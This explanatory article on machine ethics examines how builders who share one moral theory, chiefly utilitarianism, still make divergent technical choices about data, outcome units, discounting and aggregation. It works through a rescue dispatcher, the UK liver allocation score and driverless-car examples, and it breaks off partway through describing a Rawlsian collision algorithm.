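# Reasonable disagreement over the technical choices in implementing a moral theory in machines

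## How a moral theory becomes a working program

Machine ethics is a field in which computer scientists and moral philosophers study how to build machines that act ethically without a person directing each step. The machines range from care robots and driverless cars to software that sends out ambulances. Some researchers begin with an established moral theory and try to turn it into a program. This is difficult whether or not the theory is true, because moral theories are usually stated in sentences, such as "maximise total welfare" or "keep your promises", while a program needs quantities, lists and an order of operations, which somebody has to choose. Two builders who fully accept the same theory may choose differently, and their machines may then act differently in the same emergency.

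Many machines have moral effects without containing a moral theory. Engineers design an autopilot to land passengers safely, but nothing in its code represents a duty or a benefit. The philosopher James Moor reserved the term "explicit ethical agent" for a machine that represents moral principles and reasons from them. According to *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), researchers currently want to build mainly explicit agents.

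### The main theories

Most theories that builders use belong to one of three families. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Act utilitarians apply this test to each act separately, while rule utilitarians apply it to general rules and then judge acts by those rules. In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an act is right if it fits certain duties and respects certain rights, so an act can be wrong even when it would have the best results. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what a just or courageous person would do.

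*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the three theories with a scene on a subway. Some teenagers harass an elderly man, and a woman comes to his aid. A consequentialist approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement. A deontologist approves because people have a duty to help those in distress, and a virtue ethicist approves because the woman showed benevolence and courage. All three reach the same verdict, but a machine would need different information to apply each theory. It would need amounts of well-being for consequentialism, a list of duties for deontology, and some description of character for virtue ethics.

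The political philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities of income and position are just only if they most benefit the worst-off members of society. He meant this principle for a society's main institutions, not for single decisions, so anyone who programs a robot to favour the worst off is applying the theory beyond its intended scope.

### Standards and procedures

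If the builders choose utilitarianism, the obvious program would list every act available to the machine, predict each act's effects on everybody for all time, add up the well-being and choose the act with the largest total. No computer can do that, and critics of utilitarianism have long objected that no person can either.

The usual reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry, is that the complaint confuses a standard of rightness with a decision procedure. A standard of rightness is an account of what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the series of steps an agent follows to choose. Most utilitarians offer their principle only as a standard. Jeremy Bentham, a founder of the theory, did not expect anyone to work through a calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick wrote much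 the same. Similarly, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before a shot. Investing is a closer parallel, since an investor's standard may be total return, but the best way to get it may be to buy an index fund and stop picking shares.

The distinction lets a utilitarian follow ordinary moral habits most of the time, on the ground that people who try to calculate often miscalculate and do harm. But someone building a machine has to give it a procedure, and the utilitarian principle does not contain one. The builder can sensibly ask which procedure would lead to the most well-being, but the answer depends on how fast the machine runs, how good its data are and what sort of cases will come up. Two utilitarians can therefore agree completely on the principle and still disagree about which procedure is best.

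### The rescue dispatcher

When the numbers are small enough, builders usually use expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

A case adapted from the philosopher Johanna Thoma shows the method at work. Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, imagined an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two fatal accidents. At Accident 1 the team will save one person for certain. At Accident 2 it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Nothing else of moral importance differs. If every life saved counts as one unit, the sums are:

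Accident 1: 1 × 1 = 1 life

Accident 2: (0.5 × 3) + (0.5 × 0) = 1.5 lives

A dispatcher that maximises expected value therefore sends the team to Accident 2. The figure of one and a half survivors is the average that results would approach over many such calls. The ranking changes if the chance of success at Accident 2 drops below one in three, because a one-third chance of saving three people has an expected value of one life.

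*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma 2022) describes the standard approach to designing artificial agents. Designers write an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes by how well they meet the agent's goals, and then program or train the agent to maximise its expected score. Thoma doubts that a machine must always be as indifferent to risk as this approach makes it, but most builders start by maximising expected value.

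However, the phrase "maximise total welfare" does not mention probability. Classic utilitarians judged an act by its actual consequences. On their view, if the team goes to Accident 2 and saves nobody, the dispatch was wrong, because a person at Accident 1 would have lived. In a similar example from the encyclopedia entry, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes, killing the teenager. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly but hold that she is not to blame. Others judge acts by their foreseeable or likely consequences instead.

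A builder cannot program the classic version directly, because the dispatcher has to act before the outcome occurs. A builder who thinks actual consequences determine what is right will probably use expected value as a decision procedure, while one who thinks expected consequences do will use it as the standard of rightness itself. Their programs could be identical even though their moral theories differ. Machine ethicists have had more trouble with the reverse case, where people agree on the theory but write different code.

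### Free variables

In the mid-2000s Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen wrote Jeremy, an early utilitarian program named after Bentham, which looked for the act that would bring the most pleasure to the people it affected. A few years later Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit considered utilitarian theories as a basis for artificial moral agents and acknowledged that the variety of such theories was a serious challenge. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) took up that challenge in *Which consequentialism?*, a three-page conference paper. They described consequentialism as having numerous "free variables", features on which its versions differ and people's intuitions conflict.

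A summary of the paper, posted on the online forum LessWrong, lists some of these variables. Utilitarians who care about pleasure and pain disagree over how much each state is worth. Those who care about preferences disagree over what a preference is, and over whether its actual satisfaction matters or only the experience of satisfaction. For example, a woman who moves abroad may want her old garden looked after and wrongly believe that the new owners are doing it, so she feels satisfied even though her preference isn't met. All utilitarians also need a way to compare different people's gains and combine them, such as by adding or averaging.

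The encyclopedia entry divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most pairs of claims are logically independent, so a person can accept one and reject the other without contradiction. One claim is that only the best available consequences are good enough, while a rival view accepts satisfactory ones. Another is that equal benefits count equally whoever gets them, while a rival view gives extra weight to people who are badly off. Eleven yes-or-no choices would allow 2,048 combinations. Not all the claims are independent, which lowers the number, but several have more than one rival, which raises it.

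Shulman and colleagues argued that the variables matter in practice, even if consequentialists of different kinds mostly recommend the same acts. According to the LessWrong summary of their argument, research in psychology and neuroscience suggests that moral decisions come from unconscious intuitions, and that the principles people give for them are mostly rationalisations. Two human utilitarians with different formulas may then behave alike because they share unwritten intuitions, which a machine with only the formula would lack.

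Suppose a dispatcher program recalculates every few seconds which of two accidents a rescue team should go to. The team is on its way to one when the estimate of lives saved at the other moves ahead by a hundredth of a life, so the program turns the team around. A minute later the estimates cross again, and it turns the team back. This happens because nobody remembered to enter the time lost in turning, which a human dispatcher would consider without being told.

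The psychological claim is strong, and people who think that explicit reasoning produces much of our moral judgement will resist it. But the programmer still has a problem even if people bring only some unstated knowledge to a theory, because the program must either be given that knowledge or do without it. Shulman and colleagues concluded that machine ethics would have to draw on moral psychology to succeed fully.

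### Four steps from theory to machine

Shulman and colleagues were largely concerned with differences between versions of a theory. In the doctoral thesis *How to build nice robots* (Lund University, 2025), Stenseke extends the problem to engineering. Stenseke imagines a community that hires a team of experts to build a moral machine. Everyone in the community strongly agrees that a theory, X, represents their values perfectly. The team must still take four steps, each of which leaves room for interpretation.

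The first step is to understand X as the community understands it. If X is about maximising utility, then utility might mean pleasure minus pain, the satisfaction of preferences, or the reduction of suffering, and the outcomes that count might lie minutes or years ahead. Second, the team turns X into a way of making decisions. It could have the machine search for the best act on each occasion, or follow rules that tend to produce good results. Third, the team designs the algorithm, choosing a computational method, its precise steps and the data that go into it. Last, the team puts the machine to work in a particular setting, such as a road or a classroom, which limits what information it can get and what it can do.

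Stenseke illustrates the second step with a story about a robot called Benthamizer. The first model works out every consequence before it moves. It draws up a fair and efficient plan for sharing out a town's resources, but it is still calculating when fire breaks out in the square. The makers then add rules that usually lead to good outcomes. The new model is quicker and easier for the townspeople to understand, but it sometimes misses a long-term gain that the old one would have found. Both models are utilitarian, yet utilitarians could disagree about which is better.

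The community's agreement on X may be enough to guide the team through the first two steps. Stenseke argues that the choices left open in the other two could still produce a robot that "completely fails to reflect" the morality the community had in mind. This is partly because an ethicist who can guide the early steps may be unable to check the code, and an engineer who can write the code may not grasp the finer points of X.

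The dispatcher example shows that the choice of data can change the decision. Suppose the 50% figure for Accident 2 comes from records of all rescues of this kind, but teams succeed in only 30% of those at night, and the call comes in at night. With the first figure, Accident 2 is worth 1.5 expected lives. With the second it is worth 0.9, which is less than the one certain life at Accident 1, so the team goes to Accident 1 instead. If the records contain only forty night rescues, one statistician may prefer the larger sample and another the closer match, a choice the community never discussed when it agreed on X.

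Stenseke's community is a thought experiment, so it can show that such a failure is possible but not that it is common. It does have some practical experience behind it, since Stenseke built simulated agents based on virtue ethics and found that seemingly minor details could determine whether a system worked well or failed entirely. One example in the thesis is the learning rate, which controls how far a program adjusts itself at each step of training. A rate that is too high makes the program swing about, and one that is too low may leave it stuck on a poor solution. These findings are evidence more about whether a system works at all than about whether it stays true to a theory.

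The machines will often make the same decision. Stenseke also stresses that rival moral theories agree more than they disagree, and versions of a single theory would probably agree at least as often. If the team could save three people for certain at Accident 2, any sensible program for maximising welfare would send it there. The builders' choices matter when the options are close or the facts are uncertain, which is not unusual for a rescue service.

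### One theory in several programs

The systems that researchers have built vary, at least in method. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly all the consequentialist machines in their survey used act utilitarianism, but the act-utilitarian programs that Zhong and colleagues describe measure different things. Jeremy uses pleasure, while a group led by Felix Lindner used the number of deaths in its life-or-death examples and the severity of the consequences in an example about lying. Other researchers leave open where the numbers come from. Many of the programs add up the utilities of an act's consequences for everyone it affects, but Raynaldio Limarga and colleagues offer several formulas for scoring a whole plan of action.

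Virtue ethics, which many people think is impossible to codify, has led to an even wider range of designs. One system follows courses of action that a human expert has taken. In another, the designers give each automated vehicle a role, so that an ambulance carrying a dying patient may run a red light. Trevor Bench-Capon treats virtues as preferences between values, and defines selfish and altruistic agents by those preferences.

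Specialists can even disagree about which theory a program contains. Tolmeijer and colleagues had two philosophers and a computer scientist classify 48 machines by moral theory, and after several rounds they could not agree on four of the papers. When the team sent its draft to the machines' designers, 18 replied, and 12 of them proposed changes or extra citations, mostly minor.

Researchers may use these different methods without disagreeing. They choose methods for many reasons, including the software they already know, and a group that counts deaths may not object to another group counting pleasure. We need more exact terms to tell whether people who share a theory disagree, and whether they do so reasonably.

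### Fixed theories and reasonable disagreement

A moral theory is fixed, as the term is used here, when everyone involved accepts it in the form in which its adherents usually state it. For example, people who accept "Maximise total welfare" agree that consequences are what count, that the target is the largest available total, and that welfare should be summed rather than averaged. The phrase leaves open what welfare consists in, how far ahead to look and what to do when nobody can foresee the total. A technical choice is a decision that a builder needs to make to get a running program and that the theory's usual statement leaves open. Fixing the theory therefore settles some free variables, such as whether to add or average welfare, and leaves others as technical choices. The theories that people actually agree on are rarely stated fully enough to leave the builder nothing to decide, although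 a critic could object that a complete theory would do so.

Disagreement about a technical choice is reasonable when it persists among informed people who reason carefully and in good faith. The idea owes most to Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls attributed the opposed religions and philosophies of free people, even those who are not ignorant, prejudiced or merely selfish, to the "burdens of judgement", the ordinary hazards of reasoning about hard questions. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Concepts are vague and need interpretation in hard cases. People's life experience affects how they interpret concepts and assess evidence. Often there are different kinds of considerations on both sides of a question, and no obvious way to reach an overall verdict. Finally, no society's institutions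 have room for every value, so a society has to select among them.

Thoma applies the idea to artificial agents. When reasonable people disagree about the trade-offs a machine will face, Thoma writes, the problem becomes political in Rawls's sense, that of how to treat everyone fairly even though they will not reach agreement.

Rawls had whole outlooks on life in mind, and applying the burdens of judgment to builders who already share a moral theory is a further step. Sharing a theory does reduce those burdens, since people who all accept that only welfare counts don't need to weigh it against promises or rights. But their agreement doesn't make the word "welfare" less vague or add to the limited records of night rescues. A paramedic and a software engineer on the same project will also have seen very different things go wrong.

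The definition also excludes many disagreements. A builder who takes half of three to be one has made a mistake, and colleagues need not respect it as a point of view. A builder who leaves out the night-time figures because they embarrass the company that runs the rescue teams is not acting in good faith. But suppose two builders have read the same records, checked each other's sums and talked it over, and only one of them still thinks forty cases are too few to rely on. Neither has done anything wrong, even though one program sends the team to Accident 2 and the other sends it to Accident 1.

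## What counts as an outcome, in which unit and for how long

Even if the two builders settle their argument about night rescues and agree that the team has a 50% chance of success at Accident 2, they still have to tell the program what a success is worth. The program uses a formula to score each action from a list of facts about what the action leads to, because it cannot judge for itself how good a rescued person's life will be. Anything missing from the list has no effect on the decision, however much it matters to the people at the scene.

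The usual statement of a moral theory does not list the outcomes that count. Card and Smith (2020) write consequentialism as a formula in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, which makes the gaps easier to see. In its most common version, the formula adds up the expected well-being of every "entity" under consideration in all the states of the world that follow an action, and each later state can count for less than the one before. Before using it, somebody has to decide which entities to include, how to measure their well-being and how much less later states count. Card and Smith think reasonable people might disagree about the value of different outcomes, the weight of the distant future and the likely effects of an action.

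### Who is on the list

A utilitarian counts everyone equally, but a program can only count the people its builders enter. So far the dispatcher's list has held the four people at the two accidents. While the team is out, though, it cannot answer other calls. Suppose that each hour of absence costs an average of 0.1 lives among people who ring later, and that Accident 1 takes one hour and Accident 2 takes seven. The sums become:

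Accident 1: 1 − (1 × 0.1) = 0.9 lives

Accident 2: 1.5 − (7 × 0.1) = 0.8 lives

The team now goes to Accident 1. Anyone who wants to maximise total welfare thinks later callers matter, so a builder who leaves them out needs some other reason. A respectable one is that 0.1 is a guess, and a bad guess about strangers might do more harm than ignoring them. The builder who includes them can answer that leaving them out amounts to guessing zero, which is probably a worse guess.

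If a dog is trapped in one of the cars, many utilitarians would count its pleasure and pain, but they have no agreed way of comparing them with a person's. Card and Smith doubt that current technology allows fair comparisons even between people, because people differ in temperament and in how they report their feelings.

### Lives or years of life

We can add invented ages to the example. The person at Accident 1 is in their twenties and has 60 years left to live. The three people at Accident 2 are in their seventies and have 10 years left each. The table shows three ways of scoring the same rescues.

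| Unit | Accident 1 | Accident 2 | Team goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | Accident 2 |
| Life-years | 60 | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | Accident 1 |
| Life-years, at most five per person | 5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | Accident 2 |

Counting life-years seems to fit the theory better than counting lives, since a person can usually enjoy more in 60 years than in 10. A builder might still count lives because callers rarely know how old the victims are, and asking takes time. This is an empirical argument, which a run of recorded calls could largely settle. Another builder might count lives because they believe a rescue is equally important at any age. Many people share that belief, but someone who acts on it is no longer trying to maximise total welfare. Both builders would write the same code, but only the first would be making a technical choice in the sense used here.

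The five-year cap counts everyone at both accidents equally, because all four would live at least that long, so it gives the same ranking as counting lives. The builders could raise the cap to 14 years without changing the decision, so a builder who prefers eight or twelve years to five would still send the team to the same accident on this call. At 15 the two accidents tie, and above that the team goes to Accident 1.

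Years also differ in quality. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life-year, which multiplies each year by a weight, usually between 0 for a state as bad as death and 1 for full health. If the young person at Accident 1 would survive with injuries that put the weight below 0.25, the 60 years would count for fewer than 15, and the team would go to the three older people, assuming they recover fully. The weights come largely from surveys, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than other people expect, so a builder has to decide whose ratings to use. Critics object that the method treats a disabled person's life as less worth saving, and some builders will leave the adjustment out for that reason, even though they want to maximise welfare.

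Specialists have not agreed on a unit even within a single branch of medicine. In draft statements on liver transplantation, the European Society for Organ Transplantation (ESOT, 2022) listed which single measure is best as a research question. The candidates were life-years gained and the reduction in life-years lost, and the society left open whether to adjust either for quality.

The amount of detail can matter as much as the unit. Suppose the program assigns 40 remaining years to anyone under 65 and 10 to anyone older. If the person at Accident 1 is a fit 66-year-old with 18 years to live, the program enters 10 and sends the team to Accident 2, where the figure is 15. If it used the individual figure of 18, it would send the team to Accident 1. More detailed records are better if they are accurate, but a dispatcher who questions a frightened caller about a victim's health may use up the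 time in which the team could have saved someone. Card and Smith note that well-being may depend on very fine details of the world, and that nobody knows how precise a model would have to be to capture it.

### Discounting later years

Discounting reduces the value of later years gradually, whereas a cap counts every year fully up to a limit and ignores the rest. The builder picks a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 and multiplies the value of a year by γ once for each year of delay. The first year counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ × γ, and so on. With a factor of 1 all years count equally, and with a factor of 0 only the first year counts. The factor can also be expressed as an annual discount rate. A rate of 3% means dividing by 1.03 for each year of delay, which is equivalent to a factor of about 0.971.

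Health economists commonly use rates of a few per cent. At 3%, the 60 years at Accident 1 shrink to 28.5 and the expected 15 years at Accident 2 shrink to 13.2, so the team still goes to Accident 1. To find the rate at which the decision changes, we can set the two discounted sums equal:

1 − γ⁶⁰ = 1.5 × (1 − γ¹⁰)

Apart from γ = 1, where both sides are zero, the only solution in the permitted range is a factor of about 0.896, or a rate of about 11.6% a year. At any higher rate the team goes to Accident 2. At 12%, the totals are 9.3 and 9.5. Hardly anyone would defend a rate that high for human lives, so two builders who favour 1% and 5% don't need to settle their disagreement to decide this call.

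They couldn't stop if the options were closer. If the person at Accident 1 had 16 years to live instead of 60, the undiscounted totals would be 16 and 15, and a rate of about 2.3% would be enough to change the decision. Where the team went would then depend on which builder's rate was used.

Economists discount future money partly because a sum invested today will grow, but a year of life cannot be invested. Card and Smith, drawing on Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit, doubt that the practice carries over to the moral value of welfare. They compare distance in time with distance in space. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that a life is not worth less because the person lives far away, and one could say the same of a person who will live later. Card and Smith add that people not yet born cannot speak up for their own interests, which is arguably a reason to take more care over them.

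The main argument for discounting is practical. Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they reach, and a discount factor is a simple way to keep wild guesses about the year 2080 from determining what a program does tonight. But a builder can also deal with unreliable predictions by lowering the probabilities, and one who does both may count the same doubt twice. The 60 years in the example is already an average over people who die early and people who live to be a hundred, so discounting it for the chance of an early death would be a mistake. A builder could still discount it on the grounds that later welfare matters less, but that is a moral view, which "maximise total welfare" does not obviously permit.

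### Fifty points for a passenger

Discount factors and caps are at least visible in a program as numbers that someone can question. A time horizon can also enter through a less conspicuous decision about where a calculation stops. (Programmers often cut a search short to save computing time, but that is a limit on the machine and implies nothing about when consequences cease to matter.)

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, compare five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle. The vehicle moves around a grid of 20 by 20 cells that holds five victims, some hazardous areas and a safe haven. A user assigns it one victim to fetch, but it may come near others on the way. It can carry two people. Each victim has a deadline of 45 time units, after which the vehicle can no longer rescue anyone still waiting. One of the designs, which the paper labels "utilitarian", scores a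 state of the world like this:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

A victim counts as rescued once delivered to the haven, and "carrying" is the number of victims on board. When the vehicle comes within five cells of another victim who is outside the hazardous areas, the program calculates the score the vehicle would have after driving there and picking that person up. If this is higher than the current score, the vehicle makes the detour.

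In the paper's illustration, the user assigns the vehicle to John, and it passes near Sheila. Suppose Sheila is four cells away over clear ground. Picking her up adds 50 points and the drive subtracts 4, so the projected state scores 46 points more than the present one, and the vehicle goes to Sheila. By the time it reaches John, the deadline has passed. John's death subtracts 100 points, but the projection ends when Sheila is picked up, so his death doesn't affect the decision.

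The paper gives no reason for the figure of 50. If it stands for the chance that a passenger reaches safety, a figure near 100 would fit better, because the simulation's deadlines apply only to victims who are still waiting, so a passenger seems almost certain to arrive. More likely, the design needs some credit for carrying people. The projection ends at the pickup, before the new passenger reaches the haven, so without that credit the vehicle would have no reason to divert. But 10 points would work nearly as well over clear ground, where a drive of five cells subtracts only 5.

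Changing when the projection ends would matter much more. If it ran until the vehicle reached the haven, and whoever was left behind died, saving either Sheila or John and losing the other would score 100 − 100 = 0, so the choice would depend on travel time and hazards. A strict utilitarian might also ask why time lowers the score at all, when the deadlines already represent the harm that delay does to the victims.

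The experiments suggest that the early stopping point reduces the number of people rescued. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each design on 1,000 random maps. Their "dutiful" design uses the same formula but refuses to enter hazards when it can avoid them, makes at most one extra rescue, and turns aside only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. When hazards slowed the vehicle down, this design rescued more people on average than any of the others, including the utilitarian one. When hazards did not slow the vehicle, it rescued an average of 1.54 people, against 1.36 for a design that also avoided hazards but did not check whether it could still reach the assigned victim in time.

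Muñoz-Avila and colleagues credit these gains to keeping commitments. A utilitarian could reply that a program that saves fewer people than it could is a poor implementation of utilitarianism, and that the dutiful design does better partly because its check extends to John's deadline. A utilitarian design that projected to the end of the mission would have helped to separate the two explanations, but none of the five designs projected that far. The researchers set out to compare ways of departing from an assigned task, so they had no particular need to defend the formula, but someone who used it in a real vehicle would need to.

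### Choosing who gets a liver

Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that manages organ donation in Britain, has used a scheme of this kind on real patients. Its National Liver Offering Scheme matches donated livers with adults on the waiting list. Before that, NHSBT offered livers to hospitals by region, and each hospital chose among its own patients, mainly by need. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the new method should increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce the number of people who die waiting. These aims can conflict, and the scheme also has rules for other purposes, such as giving the most urgent patients priority. But within its main list, it comes close to a program for maximising one kind of benefit.

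The current rules are in NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every eligible patient on the main list:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood tests and, for people with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. It also uses six facts about the donor, one of which currently has no effect. Within the blood-group rules, the liver goes first to the patient with the highest score. The computer works to five decimal places, which helps avoid ties, but nobody can predict how long a sick person will live that precisely.

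Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, simulated three ways of ranking the patients. One used only survival on the waiting list, so that livers went to those expected to die soonest without a transplant. Another used only survival after the operation, and the third used the difference between the two. Someone who wants to save as much life as possible could choose any of the three, but they can rank the same two patients in opposite orders. A working group that NHSBT set up in 2013 had already recommended using the difference.

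The dispute over younger patients arises partly because the score counts survival only up to five years. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, explains that longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began, and complains that the limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 4 more years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 62-year-old would live 1 more year without a transplant and 15 with one. Under the five-year limit, the younger patient gains 1 year and the older patient gains 4, but without the limit they gain 36 and 14.

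| Period counted | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 40 − 4 = 36 | 15 − 1 = 14 |
| Five years | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

With the limit, the older patient gets the liver. But if both had only a year to live without a transplant, both would score 4. The limit removes a young person's advantage, but it does not by itself rank young people below older people who are just as ill.

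Doctors have reported that the scheme ranks younger patients lower. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. PSC Support also cites a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues, which found that the predicted benefit rises with age. Some older patients who were too well to qualify for the waiting list would have outscored many younger ones with severe disease. The charities ask for a longer period, which would give younger patients more credit, and for a check on the weight that the score puts on age, which this finding also supports.

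Defenders of the five-year limit can cite the shortage of data on long-term survival without a transplant. In a paper for the scheme's advisory group, NHSBT statisticians wrote that the vast majority of patients die, receive a transplant or leave the list within two years of joining it. That leaves few deaths from which to estimate survival without a transplant beyond two years, and the statisticians warned that the estimates might be unreliable. In some simulations, they used survival figures from published studies and other countries' registries.

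Two people who both want to maximise life-years can disagree about whether borrowed figures are better than a limit. The limit has a serious weakness, since it gives no value to years a 30-year-old is very likely to live. The limit was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now, after several more years of follow-up.

There was a separate argument about liver cancer. In a 2023 letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe, Harrison and two co-authors criticised the scheme's results and called for transparency. The charities cite the letter in connection with an "unintended consequence" for patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer. They understood that NHSBT had adjusted the calculation in response, and in April 2025 they were still asking whether the change had worked.

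*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) defended the score in the same journal, noting that younger people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and that the cancer may come back after an early transplant. *Survival benefit of liver transplantation for patients with/without HCC* (2023) independently supports part of this. It reports that patients with liver cancer die sooner on the waiting list than similar patients without it, but often have better liver function. Most patients without cancer gain more from a transplant. A low score for a cancer patient could therefore be correct, and critics need to show that a particular score is wrong for the patient who received it.

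The scheme as a whole has evidence in its favour. Allen and colleagues found that fewer people died on the waiting list in its first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. Attia, Webb and colleagues acknowledge that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates evened out between age groups, even as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. These results are encouraging for one of the scheme's two aims, but they do not settle whether it gains the most life-years, because two years of follow-up cannot show what a younger patient would have gained in the twentieth year after a transplant.

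They also don't cover the quality of those years, which the score omits. One patient in the charities' statement, who received a liver at 46, had such a constant itch that they could barely sleep and couldn't hold down a job. The itch is not among the 16 facts. NHSBT puts such patients on a separate list, ordered by waiting time, and for each liver that reaches this stage, the computer picks that list with a probability of 10%. The scheme therefore sets aside a share of the livers for patients whose suffering the score leaves out, without measuring that suffering.

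NHSBT updated the calculation's statistical estimates in October 2022 and, according to an NHSBT monitoring report, set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in May 2023. A larger review followed in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September response to the draft report, describes recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, to score patients by need with quality of life included, and to let patients appeal. The draft also acknowledged that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in this setting.

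Some of these changes are technical and others alter the goal. Counting more than five years, or adjusting the weight on age, could help the scheme meet its existing aim of gaining more life-years. Scoring by need could send a liver to someone who would gain less from it, so people who favour scoring by need are asking for a different principle. The review had to deal with both kinds of proposal at once.

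In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would move to implementation. Douglas Thorburn, who co-authored the study by Allen and colleagues, had worked on the review. Ian Rowe, who signed the critical letter to *The Lancet*, will lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford.

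## Combining the interests of different people

For each liver, the NHSBT computer picks the patient with the highest score, so it never has to compare one patient with a group. The dispatcher does, because three people are waiting at Accident 2 and one at Accident 1. Even if its builders agree on how well each person would fare after each choice, they still need a rule for combining those results into one ranking of the options. Philosophers and economists call this aggregation. Utilitarians seem to have the simplest rule, which is to add up how well each person fares.

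### Adding and averaging

Suppose one plan would lead to ten people with a welfare of 8 each, and another to twenty people with a welfare of 5 each. A total utilitarian prefers the larger group, because its welfare adds up to 100 rather than 80. An average utilitarian prefers the smaller group, because its average is 8 rather than 5. The two rules can also disagree when the averages are close. In an example from the LessWrong essay *Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles*, Alice can create one copy of herself with a welfare of 10 or two copies with a welfare of 9 each. Two copies give a higher total (18 against 10), but one copy gives a higher average.

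Adding and averaging disagree only when the choice affects how many people there are. Otherwise the average is the total divided by a constant, and the ranking stays the same. The dispatcher creates nobody, so its builders might think they can ignore the dispute. But programmers often use averages anyway, because averages keep scores within a convenient range, and then they have to decide what to divide by. If they divide by all four people who need help, the sums are:

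Accident 1: 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25

Accident 2: 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375

If they divide by the number of people at the accident the team attends, the sums are:

Accident 1: 1 ÷ 1 = 1

Accident 2: 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5

The team now goes to Accident 1. The last pair of figures measures the team's success rate, which might be useful in an annual report but is a bad guide to where to send the team. Total and average utilitarians both still count the people at the other accident, so they would agree that this choice is a mistake, though an easy one to make, and not a matter of reasonable disagreement.

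### Putting people on one scale

Adding up people's interests also requires a common unit. Suppose a village minibus can make one trip on Saturday. Ann values trip A at 10 and trip B at 0, while Bob and Cat each value A at 0 and B at 4. The raw sums are 10 for A and 8 for B, so the minibus makes trip A. But a builder might first rescale the numbers so that each person's best option counts as 1 and their worst as 0. Then A scores 1 and B scores 2, so the minibus makes trip B.

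If trip A takes Ann to see her dying brother and trip B takes Bob and Cat to a street market, rescaling the raw numbers destroys information about how much more is at stake for Ann. But if the numbers come from a questionnaire, Ann may just tend to give tens. Card and Smith's doubts about comparing people's reports apply here, and nobody has a reliable test for which explanation is correct. Two utilitarians who want the largest total could reasonably disagree about whether the raw or the rescaled numbers better estimate it.

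Rescaling also prevents one person from dominating the sum. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets so much more utility from resources than other people do that a utilitarian would have to give it all of them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) designed an objective for AI agents to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they have. They measure a person's success at each goal as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, partly to make people comparable and partly to rule out utility monsters.

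However, rescaled numbers can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the minibus company adds trip C, which would strand Bob and Cat far from home at midnight. They value it at −12 each, and Ann values it at 0. Bob's scale now runs from −12 to 4, so trip A, which he values at 0, is three-quarters of the way up. The same is true for Cat.

Trip A: 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2.5

Trip B: 0 + 1 + 1 = 2

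Trip C: 0 + 0 + 0 = 0

The minibus switches back to trip A because of a trip that comes last. The builders can avoid this by fixing the ends of everyone's scale in advance, perhaps at the best and worst trips of the past year, but then they have to defend those choices.

If the dispatcher counts lives, it already rescales, because it scores each person 0 if dead and 1 if alive, whether they have 60 years left or 10. A program that counts life-years uses the raw numbers, 60 and 10. So the builders who disagreed about units in the last section also disagreed about how to compare people.

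### Leben's collision algorithm

Now suppose the builders follow Rawls and agree to favour whoever is worst off. Rawls argued for this with a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be. He thought they would choose by maximin, picking the arrangement whose worst-off members do best. Leben (2017), in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, applied the idea to situations where a driverless car cannot avoid hurting someone.

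The philosopher John Danaher explains the method in a blog post, *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action it could take, then takes the action whose lowest chance is highest. In Danaher's example, four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. The car can either slow down, but not enough to avoid hitting them, or swerve into a wall.

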